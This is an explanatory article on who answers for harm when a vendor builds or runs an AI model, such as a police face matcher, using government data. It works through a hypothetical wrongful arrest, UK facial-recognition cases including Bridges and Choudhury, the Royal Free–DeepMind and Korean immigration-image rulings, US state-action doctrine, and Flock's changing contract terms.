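# Who is accountable when government data shapes a vendor's AI model

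## How government data ends up inside a vendor's model

Public bodies hold data that companies need to build artificial intelligence, such as photographs of people under arrest, case files, border records and battlefield images, and they increasingly share some of it. A company (the vendor) uses the data to build or adapt an AI model, then runs the model for the public body that supplied the data (the agency), such as a police force, a ministry or an armed service. Government data means whatever the agency supplies and whatever someone creates for it under a contract, including what its staff type into a system and, under some contracts, what the system produces. Because both sides shape how the model behaves, the agency can blame the model and the vendor can blame the data when something goes wrong, and lawyers, officials and campaigners disagree about who should answer for the harm.

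In a hypothetical case, a police force gives a vendor a large set of photographs of people it has arrested, each labelled with the person's identity. The vendor uses them to further train a face-matching model it already sells, installs the result on its own servers and gives detectives a search page. A detective investigating a theft uploads a still from a shop's camera and gets back a list of similar faces. The top match is a man who was at work in another town at the time. Officers arrest him, hold him overnight and let him go. The force says the model made a mistake, and the vendor replies that it trained the model on the force's own pictures.

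### From base model to arrest

The vendor starts from a base model, its general model before any government data has changed it. The model is a program with a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the program turns an input into an output. For a face matcher, the output is a score for how alike two faces are. The vendor chose the material for that first training, and the agency will probably never see it, but the agency can test the model. The UK government says its interior ministry, the Home Office, picked a face-matching algorithm from the company Idemia in an open competition, partly on how bidders' algorithms performed in the ministry's own test environment. Some buyers know much less. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* reports, from the agencies' 2024 inventories, that US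 agencies had no access to the source code of more than 100 systems that can affect people's safety or rights. The Veterans Health Administration was acquiring a disease-prediction model trained on veterans' medical records, and said it was "unclear how the company obtained the data".

The state mostly controls the supply of data. Legislators decide what police may collect. In England and Wales, section 64A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets police photograph anyone they detain after an arrest, according to a review of custody images by the UK government (2017). Whether police may then give those photographs to a company for training is a separate question, which some legislatures are only now considering. A bill from the German state Land Baden-Württemberg (2025) proposed to let police develop, train and test software. GFF (2026), a German civil-liberties organisation, objected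 that draft security laws would let police transfer their data to private companies for AI training, with no rules to protect it from errors, leaks or manipulation.

The force also decides which pictures to keep. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge, and nine years later the UK's biometrics commissioner found forces still keeping most of their custody images indefinitely, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Scottish reviewers also judged a "sizeable portion" of the pictures taken between 2019 and 2024 unusable for face matching, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

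Labelling errors can be hard to spot. If a clerk files two people under one name, the vendor will train its model to treat their faces as the same person's, and the pictures may not reveal the mistake. A label's meaning can also become unclear when data changes hands. In the 1990s the FBI gave the US standards agency NIST a set of mugshots of people who, it confirmed, all had "criminal records". Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18* reports that NIST, when asked whether that meant a conviction or only an arrest, deferred to the FBI. The labellers may also work for neither the government nor the vendor. Flock, which sells licence-plate cameras to US police, has used overseas workers from the freelancing site Upwork to categorise footage for training, according to 404 Media. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who collected and labelled it, under what authority, and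 how it changed.

The vendor then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It repeatedly runs pairs of custody photographs through the model, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly so that two pictures of one person score higher and pictures of two people score lower. The vendor decides which photographs to discard, when to stop and what counts as a pass. The force sees none of this unless it has negotiated a right to look, and outsiders typically know even less. For example, the police supplier Axon sells Draft One, a program that drafts officers' reports, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) notes how little anyone outside knows about the underlying models, any fine-tuning, or the written instructions that steer the drafting.

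Someone must then choose the settings. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a face search usually has two: how many candidates to return, and a match threshold, the score a face must reach to appear on the list. The laboratory tested the algorithm that UK police use to search the Police National Database, made by the German company Cognitec. At a threshold of 0.9, it produced no false matches and found the right person in about 92% of searches where that person was in the database. At 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate 0.04% of the time for White people and 5.5% of the time for Black people.

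Police chiefs, not Cognitec, chose the match threshold. They learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were losing leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches yielding a possible match from 56% to 14%. The model's weights did not change. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to say which threshold was in force, so a person on the list could not have found out.

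Hosting means running the model on computers that the host controls, while the agency reaches it over a network. In the invented case the vendor hosts, so it can log every search and replace the model overnight, while the detectives see a search page. Stanley and Yu (2026), in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, an ACLU paper, write that such control lets a company disable a camera in a dispute over fees, and has let Flock stop the security research firm IPVM from testing its products. Vendors often rely on another host themselves, as Axon and Flock do when they store police data with cloud companies such as Amazon. The FBI's security policy advises against letting a cloud company hold the keys that decrypt the data, but allows it. Vendors promise not to look at the data without permission, but Stanley and Yu object that a police department has almost no way to check. They concede that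 few departments could run everything themselves, or secure it as well as a large company would, and propose that departments encrypt the data with keys only they hold and do the analysis on local machines.

The police decide whether to make an arrest. UK rules treat a match as intelligence and never as evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer compares them again and looks for corroboration, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests. But police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know this rule and a few had relied too heavily on matches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. In the same month, a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongly arrested man sue the detective in his case,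 holding that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective had no immunity at that stage of the suit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). When they decide on an arrest, the police know far more than the vendor, because they have the whole case file and the vendor has at most a record of the search.

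Last, what users do with the results can flow back to the vendor as feedback. Axon sells a tool that finds faces, screens and number plates in police video so that staff can blur them. According to Axon's *FAQ* (2026) for a training scheme, the company uses the boxes that staff draw, move and delete to improve the tool. Whether customers must agree first depends on the terms. Police Magazine (2018) reported that agencies had to opt in when Axon opened a centre for training AI on police data. Axon's later terms (2021) enrolled customers in a product-improvement programme by default, and those who objected had to send an email. If the vendor in the invented case collects feedback, the detective who confirmed the wrong man also gave the vendor a wrong label.

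### Four routes into the output

Government data can affect what a system produces by four routes, and the difference shows most clearly when someone wants the data out again.

Training from scratch starts with random weights, and the data shapes all of them. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that other data has already set. In both cases, deleting the data afterwards does not reverse its effect on the weights. South Korea's government gave 24 companies about 170 million face images from immigration checks, without the travellers' consent, for training and checking algorithms. Travellers complained to the Constitutional Court, which dismissed the case in February 2026 because the project had ended and the ministry's contractors no longer had the data. The photographs were gone by March 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric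 Data*. Deleting them would not have changed any weights that a company had already trained on them.

Retrieval, unlike training, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system looks up stored documents or pictures when it is used and builds its answer from them. A report-writing assistant that searches old case files works this way, and so, in effect, does a face search, because the model compares the new picture with a stored gallery. UK police search a gallery of about 19 million custody images. Removing a man's picture from the gallery protects him at once because searches can no longer return it, but removing it from the training set does nothing until the vendor trains the model again. The same photograph can be in both places, as it is in the invented case, so the force could delete its own copy in good faith and wrongly believe the matter closed.

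Some vendors use corrections from users to adjust the model's weights, as Axon does with its boxes. Others only store the corrections, or use them to clean up the gallery or reset the threshold. An agency cannot tell from the search page which of these a vendor does, so it has to rely on the contract. A contract between Santa Ana, California, and Axon rules out training on customer content, with a separate clause for customers who choose to take part. It also makes the city the controller of the data and Axon the processor, terms from European data protection law. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions.

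### What "accountable" can mean

People often mean different things by accountability. Much of the research starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament, and may face consequences. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren* (2022), a German paper on automated decisions in organisations, adopts this definition. The philosopher David Shoemaker separates answerability, which means being open to a demand for reasons, from accountability in a narrower sense close to deserving blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) applies this distinction to AI. Lawyers also include duties to repair and compensate, which can bind someone who did nothing blameworthy.

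Being accountable can therefore mean having to explain, being at fault, having to put it right, or having to pay. In the invented case, these can fall to different parties. The police force has to explain the arrest because it made it, but only the vendor can explain the score. Fault might lie with the officer who skipped the corroboration, whoever lowered the threshold, or a vendor that never tested its model on faces like this man's. Putting it right would take both organisations, since only the vendor can retrain the model and only the force can clear the man's record. The man will most likely claim compensation from the force, because its officers locked him up.

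On 8 January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, and held him for almost ten hours. According to his solicitor, Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Thames Valley Police requested the arrest after a face search and Hampshire's force carried it out. His picture was in the gallery only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. The system therefore used government data through retrieval, and the model's weights need not have contained any of his data.

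Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police told Choudhury his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but told reporters that it rested on the officers' own visual comparison. The force apologised for his distress and denied acting unlawfully. The Home Office was responsible for fixing the software and was already buying a replacement. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* describes a claim for damages against Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law. Cognitec, which made the algorithm, is not a defendant in the claim as the chambers describe it.

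The duty to explain had already failed at a higher level. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

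Knowing what caused a bad match would not be enough to establish who is accountable for it. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) treats causing an outcome as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, since there must also be a person or body with a commitment to act in a certain way and the power to change the result. Paying for harm does not even require having caused it, as insurers show. Causes are also harder to trace when this many people are involved. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) takes up the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's list of the ways computing erodes accountability, which includes "many hands", the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own a system while disclaiming liability for it. The invented case has the first two, and a disclaimer in the vendor's contract would add the third.

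### Four answers and where they part

Some would hold the government accountable, because it chose to use the system on people and cannot shed its duties by hiring someone else. Others would hold the vendor accountable, because it built, tested and runs the model and is best placed to prevent the harm. A third view is that the contract should decide, with each party answering for the work it took on. A fourth is that statute and outside overseers should name who is accountable, rather than leaving the two parties to settle it in private.

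Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can trace a model's behaviour to the government's data rather than to the base model or the settings. The camps disagree about who may inspect the model, its records and its training data, and whether inspectors would learn enough from doing so. They also disagree, especially in defence, about who can change, restrict or switch off a model already in service. Finally, they disagree about who pays a person who is wrongly jailed, and whether that person must first prove whether the government or the vendor made the mistake.

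## The case for holding the government accountable

A vendor can supply a bad match, but only the police can lock someone up because of it, using powers the state gives to almost no one else. In the invented case, the force also chose to buy a face matcher, decided which photographs to hand over and set the checks its officers had to make before an arrest. People who would hold the government accountable argue that a public body cannot pass responsibility for such decisions to a supplier, whatever the contract says. They add that the arrested man knows who arrested him, and that he should not have to find out whether the fault lay in the base model, the labels or the threshold before anyone will answer to him.

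A duty is non-delegable when its holder can hire someone else to do the work but still answers for how that person does it. In a well-known English case, Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the contractors had been negligent, because the girl was in the school's care and had no say in how it arranged the lesson. Lord Sumption thought prisoners were probably in the same position. The duty in Woodland was to protect someone from careless injury, so the case does not settle who answers for a wrongful arrest, but a person in custody depends on the state at least as much as a pupil does.

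### Bridges v South Wales Police

The English Court of Appeal applied this idea to a company's face-matching model in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). In 2017 the force began a trial of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people walking past and software compares their faces with a watchlist. The force licensed the software, NeoFace Watch, from the Japanese company NEC, but compiled the watchlists of 400 to 800 people itself, mostly from its own custody photographs. When the software found a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures and could send colleagues to stop the person. The software immediately deleted everyone else's facial data. Over about 50 deployments the cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people the police had no interest in.

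Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said the cameras had filmed him in a shopping street in December 2017 and again in March 2018, when he was protesting outside a defence exhibition. On the first occasion, the system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. The force could not check whether it had scanned him but accepted, for the purposes of the case, that it had filmed him both times. He lost in the lower court in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

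One concerned privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means under published rules that limit officials' discretion. The judges found that the existing rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. One of the force's documents allowed a watchlist to include people "where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone of interest to the police. NEC had no part in this failing, which lay entirely in how the force used its own data.

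Another ground succeeded because the first had. The law requires a data protection impact assessment before any high-risk use of personal data, and the force had written one assuming that it was not infringing Article 8. But the judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. They considered its effect on him negligible and did not think it carried more weight because many others had been affected in the same way.

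The remaining ground was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. An earlier version of the duty followed a 1999 inquiry into the police response to the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. The duty governs how a public body makes a decision, not the result. Before adopting a policy, the body must take reasonable steps to find out how the policy may affect people of different races and sexes, and it must keep checking afterwards. Judges in previous cases had called the duty non-delegable, meaning that a public body cannot pass it to someone else.

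South Wales Police argued that its officers provided a failsafe by checking every match. The judges answered that people also misidentify strangers, and that checking matches one by one had not told the force whether its software was biased. The force also relied on an officer, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5% involved people classed as "white north European", almost the same share as among the correct ones. But the software had deleted the unmatched faces, so Edgell did not know the ethnic mix of the crowds and could not say whether it flagged any group more often. His own figures also showed that 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% for men, though some of the women's false alerts came from just two people on the watchlist whose faces were so generic that they matched many others.

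The force finally relied on evidence from NEC, which came only after Bridges had sued. Paul Roberts, a manager at NEC, said the training data held roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide spectrum of ethnicities, but that its precise make-up, scale and sources were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias from that information. The judges declined to decide which of them was right. They held that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable" but "does not enable a public authority to discharge its own, non-delegable, duty". The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

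The judges had no evidence that NeoFace Watch was biased. They made no order against NEC, which was not a party, and the only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. A force that had rigorously investigated the software for bias and then used it anyway might well have won on this point, because courts let the decision-maker weigh equality against other aims.

### When the training data is the state's own

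The undisclosed data in Bridges belonged to the vendor. NEC trained the model in its own laboratories and did no further training on customers' systems, so the force's custody photographs served only as a watchlist. In the invented case, the force also supplied training photographs, and it cannot say that a supplier's secrecy kept it from checking its own files. Jain said that checking for bias would require at least figures such as the numbers of men and women and of people of different races in the training set. A force can compile those figures for its own photographs from its custody records, as far as the records are reliable. The equality duty calls for reasonable steps, and this count is an easy one, so a court would probably expect more of this force than the judges expected of South Wales. It might also ask whether the force had considered whom it arrests most often, since those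 people will appear most often in the training set.

The count would cover only the fine-tuning data, though. The vendor can still refuse to describe the base model's training data, and the force may not know which of its photographs the vendor discarded. Testing the finished model avoids some of these problems, as the National Physical Laboratory did with Cognitec's algorithm, and the judges in Bridges allowed for independent verification of that kind. A force that supplies the data has a weaker excuse for ignorance than South Wales Police had, even though it still cannot see all the training data.

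### Controller and processor

European data protection law assigns responsibility by distinguishing the controller, who decides why and how personal data is processed, from the processor, who follows the controller's instructions. The agency is normally the controller and the vendor the processor. Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, a police force that acts as controller "is responsible for, and must be able to demonstrate, compliance" with the data protection principles. Regulators in two countries have held a public body responsible in cases where it gave a company personal data in bulk.

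The first was the Royal Free, a National Health Service hospital trust in London. In September 2015 it agreed with Google that DeepMind, Google's AI company, would process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records covered people treated in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*. The trust wanted to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The ICO announced in *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not adequately told patients about the use of their records.

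The regulator's other findings also concerned the trust. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) explains that the ICO judged 1.6 million records more than the test needed. The ICO also criticised the trust for starting without a privacy impact assessment and for signing a contract that did too little to limit what DeepMind could process. It could have fined the trust up to £500,000, but instead asked it to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would keep patients' confidences in future trials, complete the missing assessment and commission an audit. SecurityWeek reported that the ICO placed no specific requirements on DeepMind because the law made the controller responsible. Two years later the ICO accepted that the trust had done everything it had undertaken to do, according to Royal Free London.

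A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* calls DeepMind's involvement largely "a red herring". It argues that most of the failings would have been the same if the trust had built the app itself, because patients would still not have known and the trust would still have lacked a legal basis for the tests. That is a good argument for holding the public body accountable when the wrong lies in using the data at all. It is weaker on the contract, because if the contract did not properly limit what DeepMind could do, the trust had less control over DeepMind than the word "processor" implies. DeepMind (2017) welcomed the regulator's view that it had acted on the trust's instructions throughout, but said it needed to reflect on its own actions too.

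A patient, Mr Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of the roughly 1.6 million people concerned (Pitt-Payne and Kosmin, 2024). The Court of Appeal upheld the decision to strike out the claim. To bring one claim for everybody, Prismall had to reduce it to what all the patients had in common. Evans (2024) explains in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* that this may leave too little for the claim to have a real prospect of success. The courts therefore did not rule on whether the companies had misused any particular patient's records.

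South Korea's Ministry of Justice was the other public body. Its project to build face recognition for airport immigration was based on an April 2019 memorandum with the science ministry, according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process*. After the press revealed in October 2021 that companies had received the images, the country's data protection regulator investigated and found the project "generally legitimate". *Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) explains the regulator's reasoning. The regulator treated face photographs as ordinary personal information, but treated the features that software extracts from them as sensitive information, which officials may process only with consent or under another statute. It decided that the Immigration Act was such a statute, and that training an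 immigration system fell within the purpose for which officials had taken the pictures.

The regulator then had to decide whether the ministry had given the companies data as third parties or entrusted them with work on it. Korean law separates the two, much as European law does. Korea's Supreme Court had held in 2016 that a company with an "independent interest" in the data, beyond its fee, is more than an entrusted party. The regulator found no such interest and treated the companies as entrusted. It fined the ministry 1 million won, about $700, for not telling the public which companies were doing the work.

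Civil-liberties groups disputed that account of the companies. They asked the state auditor to investigate and, according to the Korean legal newspaper 한국법률일보, said the state had supplied real people's faces so that private firms could develop technology and obtain patents. If they were right, the firms had their own interest. Lee and colleagues criticise the legal basis instead, arguing that broad provisions like those of the Immigration Act may weaken the safeguards for sensitive data. They also note that Korean law treats private bodies that do policing work for the state as carrying out administrative action, so outsourced work remains subject to the limits on government.

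The same test works for fine-tuning, up to a point. If the vendor trains on the force's photographs, on the force's instructions, and uses the resulting weights only for that force, it is a processor, even if it chooses technical details such as the software. If it puts the weights into a product for other customers, it is pursuing its own purpose, and European law treats a processor that decides purposes and means for itself as a controller for that processing. But weights from a single training run can serve both the force and other customers. The force would then be the controller for the first use and the vendor for the second, with no way to divide the weights between them.

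Neither regulator considered a case in which a model's wrong answer had harmed someone. Streams applied a fixed formula to blood tests and was not trained on the patients' records, and the Korean complaints were about the handover of the photographs. The two decisions are good evidence that a public body is accountable for sharing its data, but much weaker evidence that it alone should be accountable for what a model does after training on that data.

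### Armed forces and contractors

International law reaches a similar result for armed forces. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission completed articles on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act, and courts treat much of their content as binding custom. Under these articles, whatever a state's organs, including its army, do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even when they exceed their orders. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. If a gunner fires on a bus because a model labelled it an armoured vehicle, the state cannot attribute the shot to the vendor.

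Contractors are usually outside the armed forces. Their conduct counts as the state's if the law empowers them to exercise governmental authority, as when a company guards prisoners, or if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An engineer who retrains a targeting model on a ministry's orders, using its imagery, would probably come under the rule on instructions. That rule would not cover the vendor's earlier work on the base model for its own market. In Nicaragua v United States (1986), the International Court of Justice set a strict test for control, holding that American funding, training and equipment for the contra rebels did not by themselves make the rebels' conduct attributable to the United States.

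The bar matters little for the shot at the bus, since the state's own soldier fired it. The harder question is whether the soldier broke a rule. A state is responsible only for breaches of its obligations, and soldiers who took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake may not have committed one. That can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person or body meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. Even if there was a breach, the claim would normally have to come from another state, not from the passengers on the bus.

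Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol also imposes a duty before a weapon is used. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty still applies when a state buys the weapon from a company. The United States has not ratified the protocol but has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (2006) calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function. Fine-tuning on new battlefield imagery could have that effect, and a vendor may do it often. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers a program that only suggests targets. States do not have to publish their reviews and few do, so the ministry that wants the weapon may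 be the only body that sees the reasoning.

### Accountable in name only

An agency can have all these duties and still be unable to meet them. In Bridges, the force lost partly because NEC would not describe its data, and the judgment did not require NEC to describe it afterwards. The Royal Free gave undertakings but DeepMind did not. The Korean ministry paid about $700 over a project that used some 170 million images. If an agency does not know why a model failed, it can apologise and perhaps pay, but it cannot explain the failure or repair the model. Immunity from suit protects some governments and officials even from having to pay. Agencies vary widely in how much they can test for themselves.

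The government's critics reply that an agency in this position should not buy the system. No law requires a police force to use face recognition, and a force that cannot find out whether a model discriminates cannot meet its equality duty while using it. The judges in Bridges came close to saying so when they said they hoped that every force intending to use the technology would first satisfy itself that it had done everything reasonable to keep racial and gender bias out of the software. Refusing to buy would also put pressure on vendors, because secrecy would cost them sales.

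Refusing a system works best before the purchase. UK police chiefs kept their higher match threshold for only a month, and giving up the whole system would have lost forces far more leads. An army will find it even harder to give up such models if its enemy already uses them. Defenders of the government's accountability can answer that the agency should have weighed those losses at the start, and that its own choices made it dependent on a vendor. That is a fair reason to blame the agency, but refusing to buy the next system does nothing for people whom the present one misidentifies. The agency can switch that system off or raise its threshold, but only the vendor can retrain the model.

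## The case for holding the vendor accountable

The vendor in the invented case also made most of the decisions about the model, from the choice of base model to the default threshold on the search page, while the force supplied only data. Because the vendor hosts the model, it can also compare searches from all its customers, notice that one kind of face keeps producing false matches, and correct the model or take it down. People who would hold the vendor accountable think responsibility should rest with whoever has these powers.

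Supporters of vendor accountability also argue that the vendor can prevent harm at a lower cost than its customers can. A vendor may sell the same face matcher to fifty police forces. If each force has to find a flaw for itself, each may discover it only after arresting the wrong person, while the vendor could find it once and fix it for everyone. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", and many lawyers would make that party bear the loss so that it has a reason to act.

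Agencies often see only a system's results. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) describes a lawsuit by teachers in Houston, Texas, whose school district rated them with software from the company SAS. The state supplied the pupils' test scores, and SAS built, trained and ran the system. No district employee could explain how the software reached a rating. SAS at first refused to show the teachers' experts anything, then let one expert examine the system at SAS's office, on a SAS laptop, with a pen and a pad of paper. This secrecy helped the teachers' case against the district but did not make SAS answer for the ratings.

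Vendors also control settings that agencies may not know about. Police in Mountain View, California, found in early 2026 that the licence-plate camera company Flock had switched on a feature that gave federal agencies access to the city's data, against state law and department policy. Another feature, active on 29 of the 30 cameras since their installation, had allowed about 600,000 searches by more than 250 other Californian agencies, according to the City of Berkeley (2026). The police chief shut down every camera and the council voted to end the contract, but by then the searches had gone on for more than a year.

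### Vendors as state actors

The US Constitution mostly binds the government, so someone whose rights the police violate can usually bring a constitutional claim against the officers but not against a company that helped them. But under the state action doctrine, courts treat a private party as part of the state when its conduct is "fairly attributable" to the state. Crawford, an AI researcher, and Schultz, a law professor, argue that courts should apply this doctrine to vendors whose AI systems directly influence government decisions.

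They compare such vendors to prison doctors. In West v. Atkins (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a private doctor treating prisoners under a contract with North Carolina was a state actor, because the state owed its prisoners medical care and they could not go to another doctor. The reasoning resembles that of Woodland, the English swimming case, but Woodland made the public body liable for its contractors, while West allowed a prisoner to sue the contractor himself for violating the Constitution.

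American courts use three main tests to decide whether a private company is a state actor. The courts ask whether the company performs a function that traditionally and exclusively belongs to the state, whether the state compelled or significantly encouraged what the company did, and whether the two acted so closely together that they were joint participants. Crawford and Schultz think that who supplied the training data is relevant to the compulsion test. In the invented case, the force handed over the photographs and instructed the vendor to train on them, which makes it easier to treat the vendor as a state actor. Oddly, the vendor could acquire constitutional duties because of the force's choices.

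The closest precedent is a lawsuit over MiDAS, a $47 million system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to search government records for signs of unemployment benefit fraud. The system sent suspects a questionnaire and treated a failure to reply within ten days as proof of fraud, although many questionnaires never arrived. Of its more than 22,000 fraud findings, 93% were wrong. Claimants sued three companies that had worked on the system, including SAS, which argued that it was an independent contractor that had only provided software. In 2018 a federal court refused to dismiss the constitutional claims against SAS, because its contract also required it to configure, test, maintain and repair a fraud detection program that used the state's data.

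That ruling decided only that the claims could proceed if the allegations were true. It is still a useful comparison because a vendor that fine-tunes, hosts and maintains a face matcher for one police force does much the same work as SAS did. The court also dismissed the claims against SAS under Michigan's ordinary injury law, leaving the claimants with only constitutional claims against SAS.

Making the vendor a defendant would let a court order it to stop or change a practice, which is the usual remedy for a constitutional violation. Courts can generally give such orders only to parties to the case. The vendor would also have to disclose relevant evidence, though a judge could limit who sees its trade secrets. NEC faced neither such an order nor a duty to disclose evidence in Bridges.

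Courts have often been unwilling to extend the state action doctrine. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that a non-profit running public-access television channels in New York was not a state actor, and stressed how few functions belong exclusively to the state. In Blum v. Yaretsky (1982), nursing homes had used a state-devised form to decide on patient transfers. The Court found no state action because the medical judgment was left to physicians. A police force could similarly argue that its officers, rather than the face-matching software, make the judgment, if they really do compare the pictures and look for corroboration.

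Crawford and Schultz accept that a company selling a word processor is not a state actor, and that their case is weaker for programs that score a defendant's risk, because a judge makes the final decision. They would treat a vendor as a state actor when its system supplies the core logic or justification of an official decision. A face matcher is hard to classify under this test because it picks out the suspect, but a match alone is not supposed to justify an arrest.

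A state that loses a lawsuit could make its vendor fix the system or hire a different one, but Crawford and Schultz use an example from Arkansas to argue that suing the government may not be enough. The agency there used an algorithm to allocate home care for disabled people, but knew very little about how its designers had written it or where the mistakes were. Crawford and Schultz also worry that governments could avoid constitutional limits by contracting out the work those limits cover. They concede that there would be less reason to treat vendors as state actors if regulators or injured people could hold them accountable under other laws. Their theory would also miss many ordinary mistakes, because a vendor can be careless without violating anyone's constitutional rights.

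### The argument from benefit

An old legal principle holds that whoever profits from an activity should bear its risks. Any contractor earns a fee, but a vendor that trains on government data may also improve the products it sells to other customers. The state is then compensating the vendor partly with data about people who never agreed to the deal, and some of them may later suffer from the model's mistakes.

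In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) measured this gain among Chinese facial-recognition companies. They identified 7,837 firms, nearly the whole industry, and matched them with a database of almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They focused on contracts with police and other public security agencies, which can give a firm access to surveillance video. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The economists then counted the software that each firm registered with the industry ministry and trained a neural network to separate commercial products, such as systems for shops, from products for government.

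A public contract also brings money, reputation and connections, so to isolate the effect of data, the economists compared only firms that had won public security contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the agency's area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They then compared how much output rose after the first contract for firms with data-rich and data-scarce contracts.

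After one year, the firms with data-rich contracts had gained about one more commercial product than the others. After three years they had gained about 1.9 more, a 20.2% increase over the pre-contract level. They also gained 2.9 more government products, so they had not neglected government work for private customers. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts. The result held when the economists counted only major releases, and when they controlled for each firm's age, funding and earlier output.

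The study measures access to data indirectly, since Beraja and colleagues knew how many cameras local governments had bought but not which files a company received. Their neural network identified a product's intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. By their estimates, firms with data-scarce contracts also went on to release about 5.8 more commercial products over three years, so richer data explains only part of the growth. They also could not tell whether a firm had reused government data or an algorithm trained on it. That distinction hardly matters for the argument from benefit, because the company gains either way.

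The agency also benefits, since it gets a better model and perhaps a lower price. The argument therefore supports making the vendor pay a share of the cost, and a larger share if it can use the data for its other customers.

### What police suppliers may do with the data

In the United States, the vendor's accountability depends largely on the contract. *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Flock works in more than 5,000 communities and passed $500 million in annual recurring revenue in the first half of 2026. The company has changed its standard terms repeatedly. Under the December 2025 version, it could train on a small fraction of customers' images, after removing identifying information, to improve its services. In February 2026 it replaced that section with a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use customer data "to support and improve Flock's products and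 services". *The Deal has been Altered Further* (Van Pelt, 2026) compares the two versions clause by clause. Van Pelt is a critic of the company and not a lawyer, but quotes both texts.

Flock Safety replied in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026) that customers still own their data, that perpetual licences are standard in the software industry, and that the new terms gave it no new rights. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the December text, which allowed training on far less data. Ownership also means less to a city that cannot control access to its data. Stanley (2026), an ACLU analyst, notes that the February terms gave Flock the exclusive right to determine the method, timing and format of access.

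Flock revised its terms again in August. Haley (2026), Flock's chief legal officer, writes in *Building on Trust* that the new terms rule out selling customer data, treat it as confidential and clarify when Flock must delete it after a contract ends. Haley describes no change to Flock's licence to use the data to improve its products. Customers must now promise that they have the right to supply the data, and Flock can cite that promise if someone objects that the police should never have handed it over. The new terms do not alter contracts that cities negotiated separately.

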